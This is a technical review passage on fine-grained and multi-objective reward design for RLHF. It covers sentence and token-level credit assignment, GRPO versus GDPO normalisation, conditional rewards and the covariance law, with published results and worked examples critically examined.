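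This approach has limits that more data won't remove. If false doses always come in confident prose, the labels can't show whether the dose or the confident tone made the answer lose. If labellers overlook false doses, the labels contain no information about them. And because the reward model learns which kinds of sentence tend to lose, it can mark down a particular false dose only if it can tell that dose from a correct one.

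The details of the reward model also matter. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, define a sentence's reward as the change in score that it causes, much as Wu and colleagues did for toxicity:

$$\hat r_i = R_i - R_{i-1}$$

where $R_i$ is the score of the text up to the end of sentence $i$. If the response's score is the plain sum of these rewards, the intermediate scores cancel and leave $R_n - R_0$. The score of the bare prompt, $R_0$, is the same for both answers, so it drops out of the Bradley-Terry loss. What remains is an ordinary whole-response reward model, and training puts no constraint on the sentence scores at all.

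Qiu and colleagues avoid this by learning a weight $w_i$ for each sentence. The sum then becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \,(R_i - R_{i-1}) = w_n R_n + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} (w_i - w_{i+1})\, R_i - w_1 R_0$$

An intermediate score now affects the loss whenever two neighbouring sentences have different weights, so the labels can train it. But many combinations of weights and scores would fit the same labels, so the model may not learn the right one.

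The resulting reward model picked the better response on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, 2.7 percentage points more often than a whole-response model trained on the same data. The reward models were also used to train policies. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V3, as judge, preferred each trained policy to its starting model on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 chat prompts. The percentages are corrected for response length.

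| Reward | 3B policy | 8B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-response model, one score | 56.0 | 59.7 |
| Whole-response model, score split by sentence | 57.9 | 65.0 |
| Sentence model, scores merged into one | 60.3 | 63.4 |
| Sentence model, scores in place | 60.3 | 71.5 |

Giving each score at the end of its sentence, rather than merging the same scores, added 8 points for the 8B policy. For the 3B policy, it added nothing on this measure and about 1 point without the length correction. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder prompts, it added 1.6 points for the 3B policy and 4.3 for the 8B. The effect is probably real, but its size varies too much to predict from two models.

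The second row is harder to interpret. Qiu and colleagues conclude that an ordinary reward model scores sentences inaccurately. Without the length correction, the 3B policy's win rate fell from 71.6% to 54.9%, and its answers shrank to less than half the length. But splitting the whole-response score improved the 8B policy's length-corrected win rate. *Segmenting Text* had found a clear failure with a similar method, so developers should at least not count on an ordinary reward model to score sentences.

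*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* also learns from overall labels, but gives every phrase-like segment its own score and averages these to score the response. The intermediate scores don't cancel, because they are not differences. But PPO works best when rewards have a stable scale, and segment scores vary with their position in the text. The paper therefore fits a curve to the mean and spread of the scores at each position and uses it to rescale them. With this rescaling, the policy's length-corrected win rate was 31.1%, compared with 27.1% for a whole-response reward. The win rate fell to 19.6% without any rescaling and to 17.3% with one scale for all positions. The published advantage of segment rewards thus depends on rescaling by position, which has little to do with credit assignment.

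The advantage was also smaller on a larger model, Llama-3-8B, where segment rewards outperformed a whole-response reward by 3.9 points and single-token rewards by 1.3.

### Dividing one score among the sentences

A developer who already has a whole-response reward model may prefer to keep it and divide its score among the sentences. The classic rule for dividing a joint result is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. It credits each sentence with the average amount it adds to the score across every order in which the sentences could be added. Suppose sentence A alone scores 2, sentence B alone scores 1, and together they score 5. A adds 2 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its credit is 3. B adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its credit is 2. The credits always add up to the total, and a sentence that lowers the score on average gets negative credit.

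*SCAR* (2025) applies this idea to RLHF. According to *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025), the motivation is that earlier methods scored incomplete responses, and reward models give misleading scores to partial text because they learned from complete responses. Shapley credit starts from the finished response, but calculating it still requires scoring texts with pieces missing, so it may not avoid the problem entirely. Exact values also require scoring many texts, since ten sentences have 1,024 possible subsets.

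*S2T-RLHF*, from July 2026, begins by estimating how much each sentence matters. It deletes one word from the sentence, rescores the whole response, and records how the score and the sentence's internal representation change, repeating this up to three times per sentence. It uses these changes to estimate the direction in which the reward model is sensitive to the sentence. A bargaining formula from game theory then turns the estimates into shares that add up to 1, and is meant to prevent any one sentence from getting nearly the whole total. A small network trained alongside the policy then divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

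In practice the shares adjust the advantage that PPO would have used anyway:

$$A_t = A\,\Big[(1 - \lambda) + \lambda\, \operatorname{clip}\!\Big(\frac{w_t}{\bar w}\Big)\Big]$$

Here $A$ is the advantage of the whole response, $w_t$ is the share of token $t$, $\bar w$ is the average share, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Clipping keeps extreme shares within bounds.

The shares are never negative, so every token's advantage has the same sign as $A$. Suppose a response has an advantage of −1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5. If the tokens in a true sentence each have a fifth of the average share, they get an advantage of −0.6, while tokens with twice the average share get −1.5. The true sentence is penalized less than it would be under GRPO, but training still pushes its probability down. Mask-DPO could give it zero penalty because a person or model had checked it.

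The shares also measure how strongly the score depends on a sentence, not how good the sentence is. The formula therefore allows the best sentence in a poor response to receive the largest penalty, if that sentence has the most influence on the score.

S2T-RLHF adds no labels, but it rescores altered text to find which sentences the reward model responds to, which a single score doesn't show. *S2T-RLHF* acknowledges, however, that redistributing the reward can't correct the reward model's own mistakes.

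The main experiment trained Gemma-2-9B on HH-RLHF, a public set of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the resulting model won 53% of comparisons against ordinary PPO and lost 36.5%. Against SCAR it won 48% and lost 43%, and a separate reward model's scores were nearly even (45.8% to 44.1%). The paper argues that the sentence is the right level for assigning credit, but its results give this mixed support. The full method beat a sentence-only version by 54.5% to 35.4% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a slightly wider margin than over ordinary PPO.

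The paper's larger claim is that its method makes training more stable. In the first 1,000 steps, the training objective changed from step to step about a tenth as much as it did with a single reward. Between steps 5,000 and 6,000, it changed only about a third less, and the reported spread of these figures exceeds their averages. In one run with a high learning rate, SCAR's reward fell below zero and stayed there for much of training, while S2T-RLHF's reward held up. This suggests that assigning credit very finely may make training less stable, though it is only one run.

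None of these methods has a convincing result on long documents. S2T-RLHF used chat and safety prompts, the policies in *Segmenting Text* wrote about 600 tokens per answer on Arena-Hard, and Mask-DPO's answers averaged four sentences. Longer documents would probably be harder to train on. S2T-RLHF already takes 82% longer per training step than ordinary PPO, and SCAR takes 131% longer. A 6,400-token report has perhaps 250 sentences, so three deletions in each sentence would require about 750 extra scores. Deleting one word from a text that long would also change the score very little, and the change might be mostly noise.

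### Using the preferred answer as a correction

The text of the chosen answer is another source of detail in a preference pair. *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to rewrite the rejected answer as the chosen one and to leave the chosen answer unchanged. During policy training, this model rewrites each new response. Tokens before the first difference between the response and the rewrite get +1. From there on, a token gets −1 if the rewriting model would have written a different token in its place, and 0 otherwise.

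This needs no annotation beyond the usual label. But it assumes that a departure from the rewrite is a fault, so a true sentence that the rewriting model would not have written gets −1.

The results are still good. On dialogue summaries, GPT-4 preferred a 2-billion-parameter policy trained with ordinary PPO to its starting model 61% of the time. This rose to 80% with the new rewards summed into one number, and to 83% with them left in place. Nearly all of the gain over ordinary PPO came from the different reward model rather than from the placement of the rewards.

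In safety training, however, the same model refused too often after ordinary PPO, and its helpfulness score fell from −3.5 to −9.6. Summed rewards barely helped, with a score of −9.2, but token rewards kept the score at −4.1 and also produced the safest responses. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the finer rewards. A single penalty for an unsafe answer may teach a policy to avoid the whole subject, while a penalty on particular words may still let it answer safely.

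### From a written critique to word-level rewards

A critique can include details that a label leaves out, such as where the error is and what is wrong with it. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns critiques into rewards for individual tokens. GPT-4o reasons about a response, writes a critique, and then quotes the spans that are good or poor according to the critique. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learns to produce the same output, so training doesn't need GPT-4o for every response. Each token in a good span gets +1, each token in a poor span gets −1, and the rest get 0. PPO uses these numbers as its rewards.

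Unlike the shares in S2T-RLHF, these rewards can have different signs within one response. In a bad answer with eight true sentences and two false ones, for example, each true sentence can get +1 and each false one −1. This is possible because GPT-4o judges each span, which adds new information, as Mask-DPO's labels do.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, Python problems and general questions. ROUGE-L measures how closely a summary's wording matches that of a human-written summary. The code column shows the average share of problems solved on four benchmarks, and the last column shows the win rate on AlpacaEval.

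| Training | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Code (%) | General questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.195 | 61.1 | 22.6 |
| PPO with a single reward | 0.262 | 62.5 | 32.4 |
| Text2Grad, no reasoning before the labels | 0.275 | 59.2 | 28.6 |
| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 66.1 | 34.7 |

Text2Grad came first on all three tasks, and it also beat PPO and DPO on Mistral-7B. Its gain over PPO reflects both a different source of judgements and a different placement of rewards within the response. A run that added up the same span rewards and gave the total at the end of the response would separate the two effects.

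The third row shows that span rewards can be worse than a single score when the critic labels spans without reasoning first. With GPT-4o labelling this way, the policy did worse than PPO on code and general questions, and on code it did worse than the model it started from.

Labelling more words didn't help either. When the critic marked about 70% of the tokens in a summary instead of the usual 30%, ROUGE-L fell to 0.196, about the same as before training. Wang and colleagues attribute this to many of the extra labels falling on function words such as "the" and "of", which carry little meaning.

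Even the good critic is rather inaccurate at the level of words. On general questions, only 46% of the tokens the trained critic marked as poor were also marked poor by GPT-4o, and it found only 22% of the tokens GPT-4o marked as poor. On code, the figures were 84% and 71%. Wang and colleagues argue that missing a poor span does less harm than penalising a good one, because a missed span gets a reward of zero while a wrong penalty pushes the policy in the wrong direction. This is sensible, but it makes the 46% more worrying than the 22%. Text2Grad beat PPO by 3.6 points on code and 2.3 on general questions. This fits the idea that a more accurate critic helps more, but two tasks with different measures can't establish it.

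These percentages measure agreement with GPT-4o, which itself makes mistakes. Agreement with human annotators was higher, between 82% and 94%. That is encouraging for short summaries and code. But the judges in the planted-error test became less accurate as responses got longer, and a critic reading a long report may well do the same.

Turning a critique into spans also discards part of it. In one example from *Text2Grad*, the critique is that a summary leaves out a writer's worry that a manuscript may be rejected. But the spans marked as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor", which have nothing to do with that omission. The summary contains no words about the worry that could be penalised, so the critic penalises something else, and the policy gets no reward for adding the worry next time.

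Rewriting the answer can avoid this problem, because a revision can include the missing fact. An older method, imitation learning from language feedback, has a model revise the response according to the critique and then trains the policy to imitate the revision. It still did worse than Text2Grad on all three tasks, with 0.259 on summaries, 62.3% on code and 30.1% on general questions, so its ability to repair omissions did not make up for its other disadvantages.

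More recent work keeps the critique as text for longer. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), a judge writes a critique of the policy's answer, and training aims to improve the policy's first attempt so that it eventually no longer needs the critique. One version can also critique and revise its own answers when in use. The paper argues that written feedback is a good compromise because it is richer than a single number and easier to produce than a complete example answer. A critique used this way could teach a policy to include a missing warning about a drug, if the judge can identify the omission.

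## Adding accuracy, format and length into one total

A program can often check a response's accuracy, format and length separately, so a developer may have several scores for the same response. Most developers add these scores and train on the total, even though the qualities may conflict, as relevance and factuality did in the 2023 experiment by Wu and colleagues.

In *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that different sets of scores can produce identical training updates once they are added into one total, and proposed a remedy. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) studied why one quality can get worse while the total improves.

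### Different scores, same advantage

Suppose GRPO compares two responses on two pass-or-fail rewards worth 1 point each, so each response's total is 0, 1 or 2. The table shows the two responses' advantages under three formulas.

| Totals | GRPO | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.707, 0.707 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.707, 0.707 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.707, 0.707 | −1, 1 | −1.414, 1.414 |
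| 1 and 2 | −0.707, 0.707 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.707, 0.707 |
| Equal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

When GRPO compares two responses on two checks, a response that passes both while the other fails both gets an advantage of 0.707. A response that passes just one more check than the other gets the same advantage. Giving different combinations of rewards the same advantages is called advantage collapse. Liu and colleagues argue that the first pair, with totals of 2 and 0, should produce a stronger update.

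In this table, the collapse comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which removes the size of the gap. With two responses, GRPO gives ±0.707 whenever the totals differ, even with a single reward. Adding the scores instead hides which checks a response passed.

GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization) normalises each reward within the group before adding:

$$A_j = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\frac{r_{j,k} - \operatorname{mean}(r_{1,k}, \ldots, r_{G,k})}{\operatorname{std}(r_{1,k}, \ldots, r_{G,k})}$$

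Here $r_{j,k}$ is the score of response $j$ on reward $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that reward. GDPO then rescales the sums across the whole training batch so advantages don't grow as developers add more rewards. Without this rescaling, some training runs failed to converge.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) had proposed the same normalisation four months earlier, for a different reason. Its concern was that the reward that varies most has the most influence on a plain total. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. The GRPO advantage then has a correlation of 0.98 with the more variable reward and only 0.20 with the steadier one. Normalising each reward before adding them makes both correlations 0.71.

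### Which distinctions survive

Liu and colleagues also give an example with three responses. The rewards are (1, 1, 0) for one check and (0, 0, 1) for the other, so every response has a total of 1 and GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. They write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here and so preserve the difference. That is true of each reward on its own, but GDPO trains on the sum:

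| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check 1, normalised | 0.577 | 0.577 | −1.155 |
| Check 2, normalised | −0.577 | −0.577 | 1.155 |
| Sum with equal weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two rows cancel exactly. The batch step only shifts and rescales the sums, so it can't restore the difference between the responses. Unequal weights would separate the responses, but they would also do so under GRPO, because the totals would no longer be equal.

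The problem isn't limited to this example. In a group of two or three responses, every pass-or-fail reward that varies at all has the same standard deviation (0.707 for two, 0.577 for three). With equal weights, GDPO therefore gives the same advantage to any two responses with the same total. Only from four responses on does the standard deviation depend on how many responses pass:

| Response | Accurate | Right format | Total | GRPO | GDPO, before the batch step |
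|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

GDPO gives the only accurate response more credit than the two well-formatted ones because accuracy varied less than format in this group. It would have favoured format if only one response had got the format right. NVIDIA's experiments used four or 16 responses per prompt, so GDPO kept more distinctions there than GRPO, though not all of them.

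An extra distinction can also favor the worse answer. Of the two answers from the start that tied at 2.1, one scored 0.9 for helpfulness, 0.3 for accuracy and 0.9 for style, and the other scored 0.7 for each. In a group of two, GDPO gives the higher score on each reward +0.707 and the lower score −0.707, whatever the size of the gap. The inaccurate answer scores higher on helpfulness and style but lower on accuracy, so its total is +0.707. GRPO would leave the two answers tied. In larger groups the size of each gap matters again, but only relative to the spread of that reward within the group.

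Dividing by a small spread also magnifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that under GRPO's normalisation, the minimum noise in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. GDPO may have this problem more often because it divides by each reward's spread separately. If a judge gives four responses style scores of 0.80, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.81, GDPO treats them the same as scores of 0, 1, 0 and 1.

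### Tool calling, mathematics and code

In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling test, Qwen2.5 models learned to write requests to outside programs in a required format. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. The table gives averages over five training runs, measured on a public benchmark of such requests.

| Model and training | Accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
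|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 31.9 | 58.4 |
| GRPO | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| GDPO | 40.9 | 82.2 |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for both models. But the correctness reward had six times the range of the format reward, so it probably dominated GRPO's total, whereas GDPO gave the two equal weight. Part of the gain may come from this reweighting rather than from finer distinctions. A GRPO run with the correctness reward scaled down would test that.

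The third row shows why a method shouldn't be judged by how many different advantages it can produce. Leaving out the division gives more of them than GRPO does, but in this experiment the model never learned the format. Recent recipes such as DeepSeek-V3.2's leave out the division for other reasons.

For mathematics, the policy got 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on AIME, a set of difficult competition problems that was one of five mathematics benchmarks in the test.

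| Model | Accuracy: untrained | GRPO | GDPO | Over the limit: untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 | 71.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

Both methods made answers much shorter but left the models less accurate on AIME than before training, though GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO. In 15 comparisons across five problem sets and three models, GDPO always produced fewer over-long answers than GRPO, but it was more accurate in only 10 and tied in one. The paper's claim that GDPO "consistently outperforms GRPO" is therefore correct for length but slightly overstates the accuracy results.

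The largest gap, 6.3 points on the 1.5B model, arose because GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 of the 500 training steps, while GDPO's kept rising. Stopping GRPO earlier might have narrowed the gap, but a method that doesn't need such careful timing is still useful.

In the coding test, DeepSeek-R1-7B trained on either two rewards (tests passed and length) or three (with another for code that runs without errors). These are averages over four benchmarks:

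| Rewards and method | Tests passed (%) | Over the limit (%) | Code with errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, GRPO | 60.9 | 12.3 | 21.0 |
| Two, GDPO | 63.4 | 12.1 | 19.6 |
| Three, GRPO | 61.9 | 15.5 | 14.2 |
| Three, GDPO | 62.0 | 12.1 | 12.8 |

With two rewards, GDPO passed more tests than GRPO, and about as many of its responses exceeded the length limit. With three rewards, GDPO passed no more tests than GRPO, but fewer of its responses exceeded the limit and less of its code had errors.

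A later comparison by another group is less favourable. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained four coding models with seven rewards and measured the share of problems solved, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 23.8 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 32.5 | 35.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 41.9 | 43.3 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
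| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 47.6 | 47.3 | 48.9 | 51.5 |

GDPO was level with GRPO on the three smaller models and 1.6 points ahead on the largest. CorrGRPO, the researchers' own method, came first on all four models. It subtracts the mean total for the group of responses from each response's plain total, then divides by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between rewards (counting each reward's correlation with itself as 1). Two responses with the same total therefore get the same advantage, as in GRPO.

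CorrGRPO reproduces the collapse in NVIDIA's two-response example. For totals of 0 and 2, the responses are ±1 from the mean, both rewards vary together, and the four correlations sum to 4, so the advantages are ±1/2. For totals of 0 and 1, or 1 and 2, the responses are ±1/2 from the mean, only one reward varies, and the sum is 1, so the advantages are again ±1/2. If a method with the same collapse can beat GDPO on code, the collapse is probably not the main thing limiting GRPO there. Hu and colleagues had an interest in their own method doing well, so someone else needs to repeat the result.

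### Rewards that come from judges

Tests and token counts are unusually clean rewards. Two studies separately normalised scores that are closer to judgements of prose, and both found larger effects.

Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more, and training with GRPO favoured it at the expense of accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs was a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini, which played no part in training, preferred the GRPO model's translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. When each reward was normalised separately, the figure rose to 68.8%.

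Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple trained models to write long image captions (*BalCapRL*, 2026). Language models judged how many of a caption's claims were correct, how much of a reference caption it covered, and how well it read. With GDPO's normalisation, a 3-billion-parameter model's score for correctness and coverage rose from 43.3 to 52.0, and its captions grew from 131 words or word fragments to 203. When the researchers combined the same three rewards in a plain total, the score fell to 38.0 and the captions shrank to 96.

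Ye and colleagues attribute the decline to the plain total not distinguishing between different trade-offs. That may be part of the cause, but the captions also became very short, and the correctness score fell, when the team kept GDPO and removed only the length penalty. The training setup seems to tend to settle on short, safe captions, and a small disadvantage may be enough to make a run do so.

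### Making an easy reward depend on a hard one

Normalisation doesn't stop a policy from optimising for whichever reward is easiest. In the mathematics test, both GRPO and GDPO earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many answers exceeded the limit. Liu and colleagues saw a clear change only at 0.25.

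Their solution, which they took from earlier work, is a conditional reward. The easy reward counts only if the score on the hard one reaches a threshold $t$:

$$\tilde r_{\text{easy}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}} \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the mathematics task, a short answer earns its length point only if it is also correct.

| Answer | Plain total | Conditional total |
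|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct but long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

The plain total gives a wrong short answer the same score as a correct long one, while the conditional total scores the correct answer higher. If a group contains one answer from each of the last three rows, switching to the conditional total changes GRPO's advantages from 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 to 1.15, −0.58 and −0.58, so the wrong short answer is penalised instead of rewarded. This doesn't require a new normalisation.

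On AIME, the conditional reward raised DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% under GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% under GDPO. Only GDPO with the conditional reward beat the untrained model's 55.4%. But the conditional reward also made answers longer. The share over the length limit rose from 2.1% to 29.2% under GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% under GDPO, still well below the untrained model's 85.6%. On the other four benchmarks, GDPO's accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +1.9 points. Changing the weight on length also had a steadier effect with the conditional reward.

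For the drug answer, a developer could count style only if the dose is correct. A fluent answer that gives ten times the correct dose would then score no better than a clumsy one with the same mistake. This requires a reliable check of the dose, and if every answer in the group gets the dose wrong, the policy learns nothing about style from that prompt. That tradeoff seems reasonable when accuracy matters much more than style, but poor when the policy almost never gets the dose right.

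### How one quality falls while the total rises

Lu and Jiang asked when training on a combined score will improve each of the qualities in it. Their answer, the covariance law, says that for a small training step,

$$\Delta r_m \;\approx\; \eta\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\operatorname{Cov}_{y}\big(r_m(x,y),\, s(x,y)\big)\Big]$$

Here $r_m$ is the reward for one quality, $s$ is the combined score and $\eta$ is the step size. The covariance is positive if, among the policy's responses to a prompt, those with higher combined scores also tend to score higher on that quality. A small enough step improves the quality if the average covariance over prompts is positive, and makes it worse if the average is negative, even though the combined score goes up.

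Their example has a policy that can produce only two outputs. Suppose the policy writes each of these half the time:

| Output | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right dose, long and disorganised | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong dose, short and clear | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If $p$ is the probability of the wrong dose, the covariance between accuracy and the total is

$$p(1-p)\,(1-0)\,(1-2) = 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1 \times (-1) = -0.25$$

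With $\eta = 0.1$, the law predicts a fall in accuracy of 0.025. The exact update multiplies the probability of each output by $e^{\eta s}$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The wrong dose has a total 1 higher than the right dose, so its odds rise from 1 to $e^{0.1}$, or 1.105. Its probability becomes 0.525, and average accuracy drops from 0.500 to 0.475, as predicted, while the average total rises from 1.500 to 1.525. After ten such steps, accuracy is 0.27 and the total is 1.73.

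When the total is a plain sum, its covariance with accuracy is the sum of accuracy's covariances with each reward. Accuracy's covariance with itself (its variance) is 0.25, and its covariances with clarity and brevity are −0.25 each. Accuracy falls because the two easier qualities together outweigh it. If accuracy had a weight above 2, the response with the right dose would have the higher total, and accuracy would rise.

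The training step works correctly in this example. The fault is in the weights, which give a clear, short, wrong answer a higher total than an accurate one. But a developer who watches only the total sees steady improvement.

### Nine ways of combining rewards

Lu and Jiang tested nine existing methods of combining the rewards. The simplest, which they call Linear, adds them with equal weights. Others adjust the weights during training, focus on the quality that is furthest behind, or compute a separate gradient for each quality and then combine the gradients.

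Lu and Jiang's main experiment used MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and held out 100 of them for testing. A response earned an accuracy point if its final answer was right, and a clarity point if it gave an answer and included either two list items or two words such as "first" and "then". It earned a conciseness point if it was shorter than the average of all responses so far in training. Lu and Jiang say that one of these qualities suffers interference if it falls well below its peak while another improves.

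On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, eight of the nine methods showed interference, which lowered accuracy each time, and the ninth failed to learn the task. Accuracy fell from a level it had reached earlier in training, but it still ended far above its starting point of 2%. On the instruction-tuned version of the same model, accuracy ended below its starting point under every method that learned anything.

To check that the combination was responsible, Lu and Jiang also trained the base model on each reward alone:

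| Rewards | Final accuracy | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.020 | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 113 |

This is good evidence that the other rewards hold accuracy back. The conciseness reward is probably the main reason, because its target is a running average that falls as responses get shorter, and the policy then has to write still shorter ones to earn the point. NVIDIA's fixed limit of 4,000 tokens doesn't push responses to get any shorter once they are within it, so the size of the effect may differ for other length rewards.

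Interference also depended heavily on the model. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with the same training procedure, only Linear showed interference. Accuracy fell from its early peak on four of the five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On Ministral-8B, for example, it fell from 0.74 to 0.51. The exception was Qwen3-8B-Base, where accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.80. That model also kept writing about 650 tokens per answer, compared with about 100 for the others, which may have left it enough room to reason.

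Lu and Jiang offer a theoretical explanation. They derive conditions under which training on the combined score converges well. These conditions depend on how much probability the model already gives to the best response and on how its internal gradients align. Calculating these quantities for current language models takes too much compute, so nobody can yet use the theory to predict which models will have trouble.

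The covariance law fits only some of the results in these experiments. On IFEval, a test of following instructions with explicit constraints, helpfulness had a negative covariance on 42% of training prompts and ended slightly lower, as the law would suggest. But on MATH-500, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36 even though it had a negative covariance on almost no prompts. In a summarisation task, coverage (how much of a reference summary's wording the policy's summary contains) fell from 0.241 to 0.054 with a negative covariance on only 2% of prompts.

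Lu and Jiang explain that the law covers a single small training step, not a whole run. It also assumes the policy can change the probabilities for each prompt separately. A real model shares its parameters across prompts, so a habit of brevity learned on easy problems may well carry over to hard ones. The law is mathematically sound, but a developer who monitored only the covariance would have missed the worst declines.

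### Raising the weight of a struggling quality

COVER, the method that Lu and Jiang built on the law, tracks how strongly each reward is associated with the weight that training gives a response. If a moving average of this covariance, $\bar c_m$, is below a target $c_m^*$, COVER increases the weight $\lambda_m$ of that reward:

$$u_m \leftarrow u_m + \eta_\lambda \max\big(0,\; c_m^* - \bar c_m\big), \qquad \lambda_m = e^{u_m}$$

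The weight never goes down, though its share of the total can shrink as other weights rise. A target of zero left the weights alone in the MATH-500 test, which makes it the same as Linear. These are the results on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, averaged over three runs:

| Target for accuracy | Accuracy's final share of the weight (%) | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Conciseness | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
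| 0 (Linear) | 33 | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.10 | 34 | 0.352 | 0.158 | 0.968 | 108 |
| 0.20 | 46 | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61 | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74 | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 | 189 |

At the highest target, 0.40, COVER reached a final accuracy of 0.435, compared with 0.358 for the plain weighted sum. That is about eight more problems solved out of 100, and a little under half of the way to the 0.535 from training on accuracy alone. The improvement is likely real but not certain, because it is about two and a half standard errors and 0.40 was the best of six targets. Conciseness fell by 0.10, so COVER still traded conciseness for accuracy.

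With targets of 0.20 and above, the covariance never reached the target, and COVER raised accuracy's weight at every step. A developer might get a similar result by choosing a higher fixed weight from the start. Lu and Jiang tested fixed weights on IFEval, setting them to COVER's averages. COVER scored higher on following constraints (0.714 compared with 0.676) but lower on helpfulness (0.729 compared with 0.764), so the benefit of adjusting the weights over time is unclear.

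COVER also helps only in a narrow range of settings. When GRPO replaced the simpler algorithm used in the main test, COVER did no better than Linear on any of the three models. It didn't prevent the collapse in the summarisation task either. At 7 billion parameters, a target of 0.10 raised final accuracy from 0.299 to 0.449, but Linear's results varied so much between runs that the size of the gain is very uncertain.

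All of these experiments used small models, with at most 7 billion parameters in NVIDIA's tests and 8 billion in Lu and Jiang's, and mostly rule-based rewards. The name "helpfulness" is misleading, because on IFEval this reward is the response's word count divided by 150, capped at 1, so padding can raise it as much as useful text. Lu and Jiang used word count to avoid the errors of learned judges, and they defend it by citing earlier evidence that much of the gain from training for helpfulness comes from longer responses.

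High scores on these rewards can mean little. One of the nine methods reached 1.00 for helpfulness and 0.96 for conciseness, two rewards that should conflict. This was possible because a response can exceed 150 words and still be shorter than the policy's earlier ones. The same policy satisfied only 54% of the constraints in its instructions, compared with 69% under Linear. In a long answer, real accuracy, helpfulness and style may conflict more or less than these proxies do.

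### Trade-offs that no weighted sum will choose

Some trade-offs are out of reach however carefully a developer sets the weights. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, make this argument about reinforcement learning in general, and it is easy to see with three drug answers:

| Answer | Accuracy | Readability | Score with weight $w$ on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
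| Exact but unreadable | 10 | 0 | $10w$ |
| Readable but wrong | 0 | 10 | $10(1-w)$ |
| Adequate on both | 4 | 4 | $4$ |

No answer beats another on both qualities, so all three are on what economists call the Pareto front. For any $w$, either $10w$ or $10(1-w)$ is at least 5, so the adequate answer never gets the highest total, although many readers would choose it. It lies in a part of the front that curves inwards, and Vamplew and colleagues point out that no set of weights can make such a solution score highest.

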